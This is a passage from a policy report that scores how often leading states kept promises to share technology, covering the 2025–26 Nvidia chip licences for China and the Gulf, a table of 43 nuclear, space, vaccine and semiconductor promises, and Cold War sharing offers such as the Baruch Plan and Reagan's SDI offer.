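After the US tightened its 2022 export controls in 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could legally sell to Chinese customers. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell them the H20, and the company wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the government, it assured the company that it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

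By then the Chinese government had grown wary of the H20. Regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down, and Nvidia denied that it did. Officials also discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

That December Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the usual presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

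Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS licensed 879,868 of them, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026, as reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that BIS approved the chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

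Hardly any of the approved chips shipped at first. The entries in the records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In August, Beijing allowed some H200s to reach Tencent and ByteDance, TikTok's owner. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

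In November about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Two weeks later Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any, and its interim chief executive gave no reason for stopping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The two figures are hard to reconcile, because at a reported price of about $27,000 each, $2.4 billion pays for only about 90,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or the estimate of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, is too high.

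The next table sets the three cases side by side.

| Buyer | Announced or requested | Licensed | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 a year from 2025, as reported | 35,000 for G42; approved buyers exempt since July 2026 | No public total; first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | 600,000 | 35,000 | About 27,000 due to go in from late 2026 |
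| China | 3.4 million | 879,868 | Nvidia sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter |

The Gulf states wanted the chips and waited for licences and buildings. China had the licences, and its own government held the chips back.

### What buyers had to accept

Some of the conditions on these sales concern security. An exporter of H200s to China must show that the customer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely, and must list remote users from countries such as Russia and Iran. An American laboratory must test samples of each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the licence allows. A company can also rent computing power in another country without importing a chip, and in November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule on such remote access. The same rule narrowed a fast track for chip-packaging firms to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries,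 according to a South Korean news report (이 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

Other conditions protect American customers. Total H200 shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order. A buyer who depends on this supply will therefore run short when chips are scarce, much as COVAX did during the vaccine shortage.

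The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location. After Huang resigned in November 2026, senior members of both parties pushed to put it and other chip controls into the annual defence bill, Hancock reports. Location checks would make smuggling harder, and a supplier that can trace its chips might be willing to license more of them. But a buyer that fears a hidden switch will value the chips less, and talk of such tracking gave Chinese regulators their grounds for questioning the H20 in 2025.

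As a condition of their purchases, the Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Press reports said that Washington withheld the first licences until the money was committed. The investment condition was part of the original deal, so it does not count as a broken promise, but a poor country could not have met it.

The revenue shares are harder to defend on security grounds, because giving the US Treasury a quarter of the price does not make a dangerous chip any safer in Chinese hands. Defenders answer that the sales keep China dependent on American technology and that the public may as well profit from them. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25 per cent on the H200 as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. A promise that depends on this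 arrangement could be overturned by the courts as well as by Congress.

Finally, buyers had to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its Chinese holdings before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and Humain has said it will not buy from Huawei. This condition most resembles the loss *B* in the break-even model, because a buyer that has cut off its other supplier loses more if the Americans change their minds. It therefore needs a more reliable promise than before, yet G42's approval expires in April 2027.

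### Did denial build China's chip industry?

Huang argued for years that export controls would create the competitor they were meant to hold back. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, and in October that it had fallen to zero. James reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the market by August 2026. China also set up a third national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as the first two together. Revenue at Naura, the country's biggest maker of chip tools, rose from about 10 billion yuan in 2021 to 30 billion in 2024.

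These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because China was already building up its chip industry before the October 2022 controls. It launched its first chip fund in 2014, and in 2015 it set a target of making 70 per cent of the chips it used within ten years. Naura's revenue grew by about 60 per cent in 2021, faster than in any of the three years after the controls. Denial had arguably begun by then, since the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in 2020, but this makes the effect of any single measure very difficult to isolate.

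The opposing view is that the controls did roughly what they were meant to do, which was to limit how many good chips China could make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia had sold China about a million H20s in 2024. Many of Huawei's chips also contained parts that TSMC had made for a front company before discovering the real customer. SMIC was making 7-nanometre phone chips by 2023, about five years after TSMC and without the most advanced lithography machines. The Dutch government had licensed the sale of one such machine to a Chinese customer in 2018, but under American pressure it let the licence lapse before the machine shipped. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

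I find the opposing reading more convincing up to 2025 and Huang's more convincing since. Controls on chips and tools held down Chinese output but also guaranteed customers to any Chinese firm that could produce something usable. The Dutch and American governments could delay those firms, but they could not make the customers return to Nvidia. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing mostly refused it.

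Beijing's refusal does not prove that Chinese chips had caught up. Chinese internet companies wanted the H200, and Beijing would not have needed to keep it out if the local product had been as good. It was protecting an industry that still needed protection, even though this somewhat hurt its AI developers. Europe made a similar choice when it paid for Ariane while American rockets were available, and in both cases an unreliable supplier had made the choice easier to justify. By changing its mind so often, the United States probably hurt its ability to use access to the Chinese market as a bargaining tool more than it hurt its position in the market itself.

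### Scoring the semiconductor promises

The open-ended exemptions for the Korean and Taiwanese plants count as cut back because yearly licences replaced them. The H20 promise also counts as cut back, because the government gave Nvidia its assurance in July 2025 but did not tell it about the revenue share until August. The H200 promise counts as kept, because BIS granted the licences and the announcement included the revenue share. The H200 score would change if Washington turned out to have caused the halt in Nvidia's shipments.

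My score for the Emirati quota is the least certain. It rests on press reports of a ceiling, and a lenient judge would call the quota untested until the campus is running. I counted the quota as cut back because the reports gave 2025 as the first year, and licences for that year came late and covered far fewer chips.

| Promise | Main conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, 2022: American tools for their Chinese plants for one year | Existing plants only | Kept |
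| US to the same companies, 2023–24: the same with no end date | Approved list of tools | Cut back |
| US to the United Arab Emirates, 2025: up to 500,000 advanced chips a year | Matching investment; security rules | Cut back |
| US to Nvidia and its Chinese customers, July 2025: licences for the H20 | 15 per cent of revenue, added in August | Cut back |
| US to G42 and Humain, November 2025: up to 35,000 advanced chips each | Security and reporting rules | Untested |
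| US to approved Chinese companies, December 2025: licences for the H200 | 25 per cent share; volume cap; testing; checks on users | Kept |

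## How often were promises kept, and what did the conditions do?

The record in the four technologies includes 43 promises specific enough to be broken. Leading states kept 13, cut back 18 and broke four, and eight remain untested. In the table, a dash means the promise had no condition.

| Promiser | Recipient | Promise | Conditions at signing | Conditions added later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
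| *Nuclear* | | | | | |
| US | Britain | Exchange on the bomb, 1943 | Consent before use; US sets post-war commercial terms | – | Kept |
| US | Britain | Full collaboration after the war, 1944 | Ends only by joint agreement | Safeguards first, 1946 | Broken |
| US | Britain | Weapons data and materials, 1958 | Help with joint defence; own progress on weapons | – | Kept |
| USSR | China | Sample bomb and data, 1957 | Political loyalty, implied | – | Broken |
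| USSR | China | Nuclear plants and experts, 1957 | Political loyalty, implied | – | Cut back |
| US | Friendly states | Research reactor grants, 1955 | Peaceful use | – | Kept |
| US | IAEA | 5,000 kg of uranium-235, 1956 | Agency safeguards | – | Untested |
| IAEA members | Other members | Technical cooperation targets, yearly | Peaceful use; some safeguards | – | Cut back |
| IAEA | Members | Emergency reactor fuel, 2010 | Full safeguards; market price | – | Untested |
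| US | Foreign utilities | Equitable access to enrichment, to 1974 | Same terms as American buyers | Longer contracts, 1973; plutonium recycling for some, 1974 | Cut back |
| US | India | Tarapur fuel for 30 years, 1963 | Safeguards on the station; American fuel only | Safeguards on all facilities, 1978 | Cut back |
| US | North Korea | Two reactors by 2003, 1994 | Freeze at Yongbyon; inspections before key parts | – | Broken |
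| US | North Korea | Yearly fuel oil, 1994 | Freeze at Yongbyon | – | Cut back |
| US | Australia | Three submarines from 2032, 2023 | No enrichment or reprocessing; money for shipyards | President certifies each sale | Untested |
| *Space* | | | | | |
| US | Europe | Share in shuttle, tug and station, 1969 | Substantial funding | Discouraging terms on the parts left, 1972 | Cut back |
| US | Europe | Satellite launches, 1970 | Part in post-Apollo work; Intelsat's rules | Two-thirds vote in Intelsat, 1971 | Cut back |
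| US | Europe | Purchase of a second Spacelab, 1973 | Europe pays for the first | – | Kept |
| US | France, West Germany | Symphonie launches, 1974 | Fee; experimental use | – | Kept |
| USSR | India | Rocket engines, 1991 | Payment | – | Kept |
| USSR | India | Know-how for the engines, 1991 | Payment | Missile export rules, 1993 | Broken |
| US | All countries | Free GPS for civilian aircraft, 1983 | Less accurate signal | – | Kept |
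| US | All countries | Six years' notice before ending free GPS, 1994 | – | – | Untested |
| US | All countries | End to deliberate GPS errors, 1996 | Yearly review from 2000 | – | Kept |
| US | Station partners | Laboratory space and crew time, 1998 | Hardware; running costs | – | Cut back |
| US | Canada | Two lunar flights, 2020 | Robotic arm | – | Cut back |
| US | Europe | Three flights to Gateway, 2020 | Modules | – | Cut back |
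| US | Japan | Two Moon landings, 2024 | Rover | – | Untested |
| *Biotechnology* | | | | | |
| Rich WTO members | Poorest members | Incentives for technology transfer, 1995 | Patent protection, after grace periods | – | Cut back |
| COVAX | Its members | 2 billion doses in 2021 | Vaccination plan; liability cover | – | Cut back |
| G7 | Poorer countries | 870 million doses by end of 2022 | COVAX's terms for most | – | Kept |
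| US | Other countries | 80 million doses by June 2021 | – | – | Cut back |
| US | Other countries | 1.1 billion doses by September 2022 | COVAX's terms for most | – | Cut back |
| EU | Poorer countries | 100 million doses in 2021 | COVAX's terms for most | – | Kept |
| China | Other countries | 2 billion doses in 2021 | Payment for most | – | Kept |
| China | Africa | 600 million donated doses, 2021 | – | – | Cut back |
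| Influenza vaccine makers | WHO | Share of pandemic output, from 2011 | Virus samples | – | Untested |
| Participating makers | WHO | 20 per cent of pandemic output, 2025 | Samples; annex; 60 ratifications | – | Untested |
| *Semiconductors* | | | | | |
| US | Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC | Tools for plants in China for a year, 2022 | Existing plants only | – | Kept |
| US | The same | The same with no end date, 2023–24 | Approved list of tools | Yearly licences; no expansion, 2025 | Cut back |
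| US | United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 chips a year, 2025 | Matching investment; security rules | – | Cut back |
| US | Nvidia and Chinese buyers | H20 licences, July 2025 | – | 15 per cent revenue share, August | Cut back |
| US | G42, Humain | Up to 35,000 chips each, 2025 | Security and reporting rules | – | Untested |
| US | Approved Chinese buyers | H200 licences, December 2025 | 25 per cent share; volume cap; tests; user checks | – | Kept |

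### The rates, and how far they move

The last column of the next table leaves out the untested promises.

| | Promises | Kept | Cut back | Broken | Untested | Kept, of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 14 | 3 (21%) | 5 (36%) | 3 (21%) | 3 (21%) | 27% |
| Space | 13 | 5 (38%) | 5 (38%) | 1 (8%) | 2 (15%) | 45% |
| Biotechnology | 10 | 3 (30%) | 5 (50%) | 0 | 2 (20%) | 38% |
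| Semiconductors | 6 | 2 (33%) | 3 (50%) | 0 | 1 (17%) | 40% |
| All four | 43 | 13 (30%) | 18 (42%) | 4 (9%) | 8 (19%) | 37% |
| All, lenient scoring | 41 | 15 (37%) | 15 (37%) | 2 (5%) | 9 (22%) | 47% |
| All, strict scoring | 43 | 10 (23%) | 20 (47%) | 5 (12%) | 8 (19%) | 29% |

Leading states seldom abandoned a promise altogether. Of the 22 failures, 18 were deliveries that were late, incomplete or subject to new conditions. The nuclear record is the worst, but two of its three broken promises concerned nuclear weapons.

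The lenient row shows the result of giving the promiser the benefit of the doubt in seven cases. Britain's 1944 promise and the Russian know-how move to "cut back", the IAEA targets and the larger American vaccine pledge to "kept", and the Emirati quota to "untested". The two offers to Europe after Apollo are left out as opening bids. In the strict row, GPS scores lower because it arrived five years late, and China's two billion doses are reduced to the independent trackers' figures. The strict row also counts the H200's volume cap and tests as late conditions, because Washington published them a month after the announcement, and assumes that Europe gets no further lunar flights. Even under the lenient scoring, just under half of the tested promises were kept.

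The number of broken promises depends more on how deals are divided up than the share of promises kept does. The Soviet accord with China, the North Korean agreement and India's engine contract each fill two rows. If each deal is scored once, only Roosevelt's 1944 promise to Churchill counts as broken, while the kept share of tested promises hardly changes, at 38 per cent.

Whether a state should accept a promise with a 37 per cent chance of full delivery depends on what a cut-back share is worth to it. In the earlier worked example, where racing was worth 20 and a kept promise 40, the state should accept if a cut-back share is worth at least about 12.

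These figures exclude the broad clauses of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. States' practice has only partly matched the wording of these clauses. Counting all three as cut back would lower the share of promises kept from 37 to 34 per cent.

### What a few dozen cases can show

The 35 tested promises are not a random sample. If they were, the true rate of keeping could lie anywhere between about 23 and 54 per cent. For the five tested semiconductor promises, the range would be 12 to 77 per cent, which is too wide to be informative. The United States made 29 of the 43 promises, so this is mostly one country's record, although its rate (9 kept of 24 tested) is about the same as everyone else's (4 of 11).

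Failed promises are easier to find than kept ones that drew little attention. Tarapur and the North Korean reactors led to hearings, votes and many histories. The American research reactor grants reached more than twenty countries with little controversy, but they take up only one row of the table. If twenty of those countries each had a row, the share of promises kept would rise from 37 to 59 per cent.

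Nobody knows how many such deliveries are missing. *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Keeley, 2024) records 4,844 agreements among 146 parties. The 2009 edition had 2,269, and much of the growth came from records that had become accessible online. Keeley warns that the list is neither complete nor a proper sample, and that an agreement does not prove that anything happened under it. Failures go unrecorded too. *The global race for nuclear energy agreements* (Energy for Growth Hub, 2025) still maps Russian memoranda with countries such as Finland and Japan, which have in effect ended cooperation over the war in Ukraine but never formally cancelled the memoranda.

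The counting rule biases the result in the opposite direction, because leaders tend to attach numbers to what they already intend to do. The net effect of these biases cannot be calculated.

### Summit pledges and alliances

University of Toronto researchers report a much better record for the G7. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives members an average of 80 per cent for compliance with 20 commitments chosen from 148. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit, puts the all-time average at 78 per cent.

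Part of the gap comes from the scale, which gives partial compliance 50 per cent. Scored that way, the 35 tested sharing promises average 63 per cent. The rest probably comes from the kind of promises the G7 makes. One of its 20 commitments, which scored 81 per cent, reiterates the leaders' commitment to "peace and stability in the Middle East" and would not have qualified for the table here. The lowest score, 31 per cent, went to a specific pledge to produce a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. Individual members received 160 scores, of which 106 (66 per cent) were for full compliance, compared with 37 per cent for the technology promises.

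In research on alliances, the measured rate of promise-keeping depends heavily on what counts as a promise. Earlier studies found that allies joined their partners in war only about a quarter of the time. But many treaties cover only certain enemies or regions, and some do not oblige anyone to fight. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared what allies did with what each treaty required, and found that they kept their commitments 74.5 per cent of the time.

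These studies generally sort alliances into honoured and violated. Storm objects that this treats an ally who sends arms or makes a limited show of force, without entering the war, as having done nothing. If promises to share technology were sorted the same way, the share kept would be 37 per cent if cut-back promises counted as failures and 89 per cent if they counted as kept. A single rate for either alliance or sharing promises is therefore close to meaningless without the rule used to count partly kept promises.

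Two findings from this research do apply to technology sharing. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* reports lower reliability after 1945, especially for multilateral alliances, but traces this to a few closely related cases, and the sharing record also depends on a few related cases. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* found that states broke commitments more often when their power or policymaking had changed since signing, and that major powers broke them more often than other states. A frontrunner is usually a major power. Several failures in the table also followed a change at home, including Truman's succession in 1945 and the change of administration before Washington withdrew the Korean and Taiwanese exemptions in 2025.

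### What the conditions did

**Inspection** protected a promise as long as the scope of the inspections stayed fixed. At Tarapur, trouble came only when Congress demanded wider inspections. American law now at least makes the grounds for a cut-off public. They include a nuclear test, ending or seriously violating safeguards, work of direct significance for a bomb, and breaking the cooperation agreement (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). But the recipient has no say in whether it has crossed one of these lines. The president decides, and may waive the penalty unless Congress objects.

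**Limits on use and resale** made some promises easy to keep by narrowing them. The promises of the Symphonie launches, the 1943 exchange with Britain, the degraded GPS signal and the one-year exemption for chip plants were all narrow, and all count as kept.

Other limits let the supplier refuse each time. American agreements require US consent before a partner reprocesses fuel or passes it on. Until 1988, Japan had to ask for approval to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. A revised agreement then gave consent in advance for thirty years, as Kerr and Nikitin recount. Washington gave up some control, and Japanese planners could rely on having permission. India, by contrast, had promised to run Tarapur only on American fuel, as its foreign minister recalled in the Indian Parliament (1981), and that promise kept it from lining up the alternative it later needed.

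Promises that required the recipient to **give up a capability** have the poorest record. The two promises to North Korea required it to freeze its nuclear program, and Washington wanted Europe to drop its own rocket in return for launches. None of the three was kept in full. North Korea's terms called for a freeze first and dismantling later, which limited its loss but did not get the reactors built.

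A condition of **political alignment** mostly gave the promiser a way out of the promise, because no inspector can verify loyalty and only the promiser judges it. Shen and Xia, in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue from Chinese archives that Soviet nuclear help rose when Khrushchev needed Mao's backing against rivals at home, and had shrunk by 1959, when his position was secure. China's failure to hand over a captured American missile for study made matters worse. By this account, Soviet help depended on Khrushchev's own needs, and China could not have preserved it through good behaviour alone.

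American law also sets political conditions. It bars nuclear exports to countries that Washington designates as sponsors of terrorism, and a 2010 law restricts licences for countries whose companies have faced sanctions over certain nuclear dealings with Iran. Congress held up use of the 1985 cooperation agreement with China until 1998, partly over the Tiananmen crackdown. That agreement is not in the table because it permitted trade without promising it.

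**Payment** helped most when the buyer paid for a finished product, as when Russia delivered India's engines and the United States launched Symphonie for a fee. Partners who paid in hardware were much more exposed, as the cancellation of Gateway showed. A demand for money could also be added as a late condition, as Nvidia found with the H20.

### Which explanations fit

The next table sorts the 35 tested promises in four ways.

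| Tested promises | Number | Kept | Cut back | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Products, services, money or training | 27 | 11 | 15 | 1 |
| To allies and close partners | 16 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| To rivals | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| To others | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Agreed in a document | 17 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Offered or announced by one side | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditions unchanged | 27 | 13 | 12 | 2 |
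| Conditions added later | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Know-how is the most promising explanation for why promises were broken. Three of the four broken promises offered it, but only eight of all 35 did. If the four had been spread at random, three or more would have been know-how promises only about 3 per cent of the time. But two of those three scores, for Britain in 1944 and for India's engine technology, are debatable, and under the lenient scoring only one know-how promise and one other promise were broken. The two know-how promises that were kept were both made to Britain, which contributed its own scientists in 1943 and had its own bomb in 1958.

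Leading states kept 38 per cent of tested promises to allies and 40 per cent of those to countries that were neither allies nor rivals, so alliance made almost no difference. The four promises to rivals went to only two countries, North Korea and China, so there is least evidence about the group that supporters of sharing most want to know about.

Written agreements were kept less often than announcements, and all four broken promises were based on written agreements. This is probably because governments write agreements for large projects lasting decades, while many of the announcements concerned vaccine doses or a signal that the promiser was already producing. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a signature helps with a promise of a given size.

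The last pair of rows is partly circular, because the counting rule lowers a promise's score when a late condition reduces or blocks delivery. The more useful figure is that 14 of the 22 failures happened without any new condition. Budgets ran short, factories fell behind, plans changed or the two governments fell out. Most of these promises would still have failed if the frontrunner had frozen its conditions at signing.

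New conditions need not apply to existing partners, though. In a defence law for 2020, Congress made it harder to conclude nuclear agreements with countries that do not apply the Additional Protocol, but it exempted governments that already had an agreement in force. In 1978, it had given existing partners only a grace period.

The number of suppliers seems to affect how much damage a broken promise does more than whether the promise is broken. When the United States was the only Western source of heavy launches and enriched uranium, it could change its terms, and customers had to wait years for alternatives from Ariane, Urenco and Eurodif. India, by contrast, could replace its American fuel. Nuclear buyers now have few suppliers to choose from. *The international technological nuclear cooperation landscape*, by Jewell, Vetier and Garcia Cabrera, found that six countries were suppliers in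 over 90 per cent of the agreements of 2000 to 2015, and that Russia alone accounted for about half of those covering reactors, fuel and waste.

A second supplier also helps less if it adopts the first one's conditions. When France announced in 1993 that it too would stop fuelling Tarapur, some Indian officials called the decision a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993).

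## Did offers between rivals slow an arms race?

Only four of the 35 tested promises went to rivals, but leading states have also made rivals some of their boldest offers. The United States offered the Soviet Union a world authority over atomic energy, a joint stock of bomb material and a share in missile defences. The count excludes these offers because none reached the point where a delivery was due, but they are the most direct evidence on whether a leader can calm a rival by sharing.

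### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A State Department group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop a determined government from building a bomb. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants across many countries, so that no state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate, and Baruch changed the plan before presenting it to the United Nations that June.

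In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once a control system was working and punishments for violators were in place. It would then also give full information on producing atomic energy to an international authority, rather than to Moscow. Other countries could run research reactors and some power plants under licence, with material leased from the authority.

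The main difficulty was the order of these steps. The authority would survey the world's uranium as one of its first tasks, so Moscow would have had to disclose its deposits near the start. Washington would hand over its plants and bombs only in later stages, for which Baruch gave no dates. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could stop partway having lost very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same point in a letter to the president that July, which History Matters reproduces. He thought Moscow could bargain only with information about its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Washington was asking for both before deciding whether to continue. He also listed what other countries could see the United States doing in the meantime, including testing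 atomic bombs at Bikini, making more of them and seeking air bases across half the globe.

American officials had a serious reason for this order. Wu's (1972) study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan*, recounts that Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime science chief, feared giving up the bomb in one step because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Lilienthal's experts first left out a schedule because they thought it was bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan, but Acheson's committee insisted on one. Bush wanted the stages to be clear enough to make the plan acceptable, but the officials left the details to the negotiators.

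Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, so at the time only the United States would disarm. The proposal did not provide for inspections, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, and Truman refused to "throw away our gun" on those terms. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko complained that the American plan put off the ban indefinitely and sought a monopoly for one country.

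Baruch also insisted that no great power could veto the punishment of violators, which gave Moscow an avoidable reason to object. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, critics pointed out at the time that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it despite a veto.

The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. After a scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose any verification, Joseph Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto, and Wu reports that the Soviets would accept only periodic visits to declared plants. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.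 The Soviets objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *International Control*. The plan failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

People still disagree about whether the offer was sincere. The foreword to Wu's study calls it "an early, serious attempt" at international control, while some historians regard it as propaganda. The disagreement is partly about whose sincerity matters. Acheson and Lilienthal's group seems to have believed that its plan could work. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had, and that both it and Moscow were negotiating for propaganda purposes. Truman wanted a negotiator whom conservative senators would trust and chose Baruch, whose changes made it easier for the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to dismiss the plan as a "veiled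 monopoly", according to American Scientist. In a remark quoted by Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Oppenheimer later described the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

Most plausibly, Washington would have given up the bomb if Moscow had met every condition, but did not expect Moscow to meet them. Such an offer can be sincere without slowing an arms race. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

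### Eisenhower's pool as arms control

Eisenhower's joint stockpile did not require Moscow to open its territory first, but it still favoured the leading state. Eisenhower wrote in his diary in December 1953 that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

At the time the United States had about 1,200 warheads and the Soviet Union about 120. If Moscow had given up the material for 60 warheads and Washington had given up three times as much, the Americans would have kept about 1,020 warheads and the Soviets 60. The American lead would have grown from 10:1 to 17:1.

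Soviet diplomats made different objections. They said the pool would not stop either side from making more bombs, and that the power reactors it was meant to fuel would produce plutonium. They wanted both sides to renounce the use of atomic weapons before discussing a pool.

The closest the two governments came to a contribution was pledging uranium-235 to the new IAEA in 1956. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. The next table uses that figure to compare the pledges with the Federation of American Scientists' warhead estimates.

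| | Warheads, 1953 | Warheads, 1960 | Uranium-235 pledged, 1956 | Pledge in bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1,200 | about 18,600 | 5,000 kg | 200 |
| Soviet Union | about 120 | about 1,600 | 50 kg | 2 |

The American pledge equalled about 1 per cent of the American arsenal of 1960, and the Soviet pledge about a tenth of 1 per cent of the Soviet one. Even if the agency had drawn on all of this uranium, neither arsenal would have been noticeably smaller.

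A large pool might have worked better, but nobody tried one. In 1963 the United States offered to move 60 tonnes of weapons uranium to civilian use if the Soviet Union moved 40 tonnes; the Soviets did not accept.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find ways of shooting down ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders feared that a country protected by such a shield could strike first without worrying about retaliation. Within days of the announcement, Reagan suggested that a future president could offer the defences to the Soviet Union, so that both countries could scrap their missiles.

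In July 1986 President Ronald Reagan proposed more precise terms for sharing missile defences in a letter to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. If either side wanted to deploy defences after 1991, it would first have to offer a plan for sharing their benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If the two governments could not agree on a plan within two years, either could deploy alone. The Soviet Union could therefore wait seven years and still face an American shield without receiving any of its benefits.

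The two leaders met at Reykjavik that October and came close to agreeing to abolish ballistic missiles. When Reagan repeated the offer to share SDI, Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously. According to the American record, he pointed out that the United States would not share oil-well equipment, computer-guided machine tools or even milking machines with the Soviet Union, and said that sharing SDI would be a "second American revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the programme if he thought its benefits could not be shared. The meeting ended without agreement the next day because Gorbachev wanted SDI testing confined to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused.

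The machine tools and oil equipment were good examples. Washington and its allies used CoCom to keep advanced machine tools from the Soviet bloc, partly because such tools could make quieter submarine propellers. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in 1981, Reagan restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union and tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. These goods mattered much less to American security than a working missile shield. Gorbachev had to estimate how likely Washington was to hand over its most sensitive military technology, and its long record of refusing to share less sensitive goods was the best evidence available.

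Reagan was probably sincere, and even aides who thought the idea impractical tended to believe he was. But he had little more than two years left in office and the defences did not exist, so a later president would have had to keep the promise. In December 1987 Congress also barred the transfer of SDI technology to the Soviet Union unless the president certified that the transfer served peace and the national interest. The programme never produced a missile shield.

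### The warning centre that never opened

The plan for a joint warning centre was much more modest. In January 1995 Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Russia's warning satellites had gaps in coverage, so further false alarms seemed likely. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would exchange data on missile launches.

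The two countries had already tried the idea. Around New Year 2000, when governments feared that computers would fail when the date changed, Russian officers spent about three weeks alongside American officers at a temporary centre in Colorado.

The permanent centre was due to open in 2001 but never did. The governments argued over whether Russia could tax American equipment for the site and who would be liable for accidents during the work. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in 2009 to open it, but that effort also failed. The tally omits the centre because both governments were to supply data, so there is no single frontrunner to score. Counting it as a broken promise would lower the share of tested promises that were kept from 37 to 36 per cent.

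### Safety know-how that rivals did share

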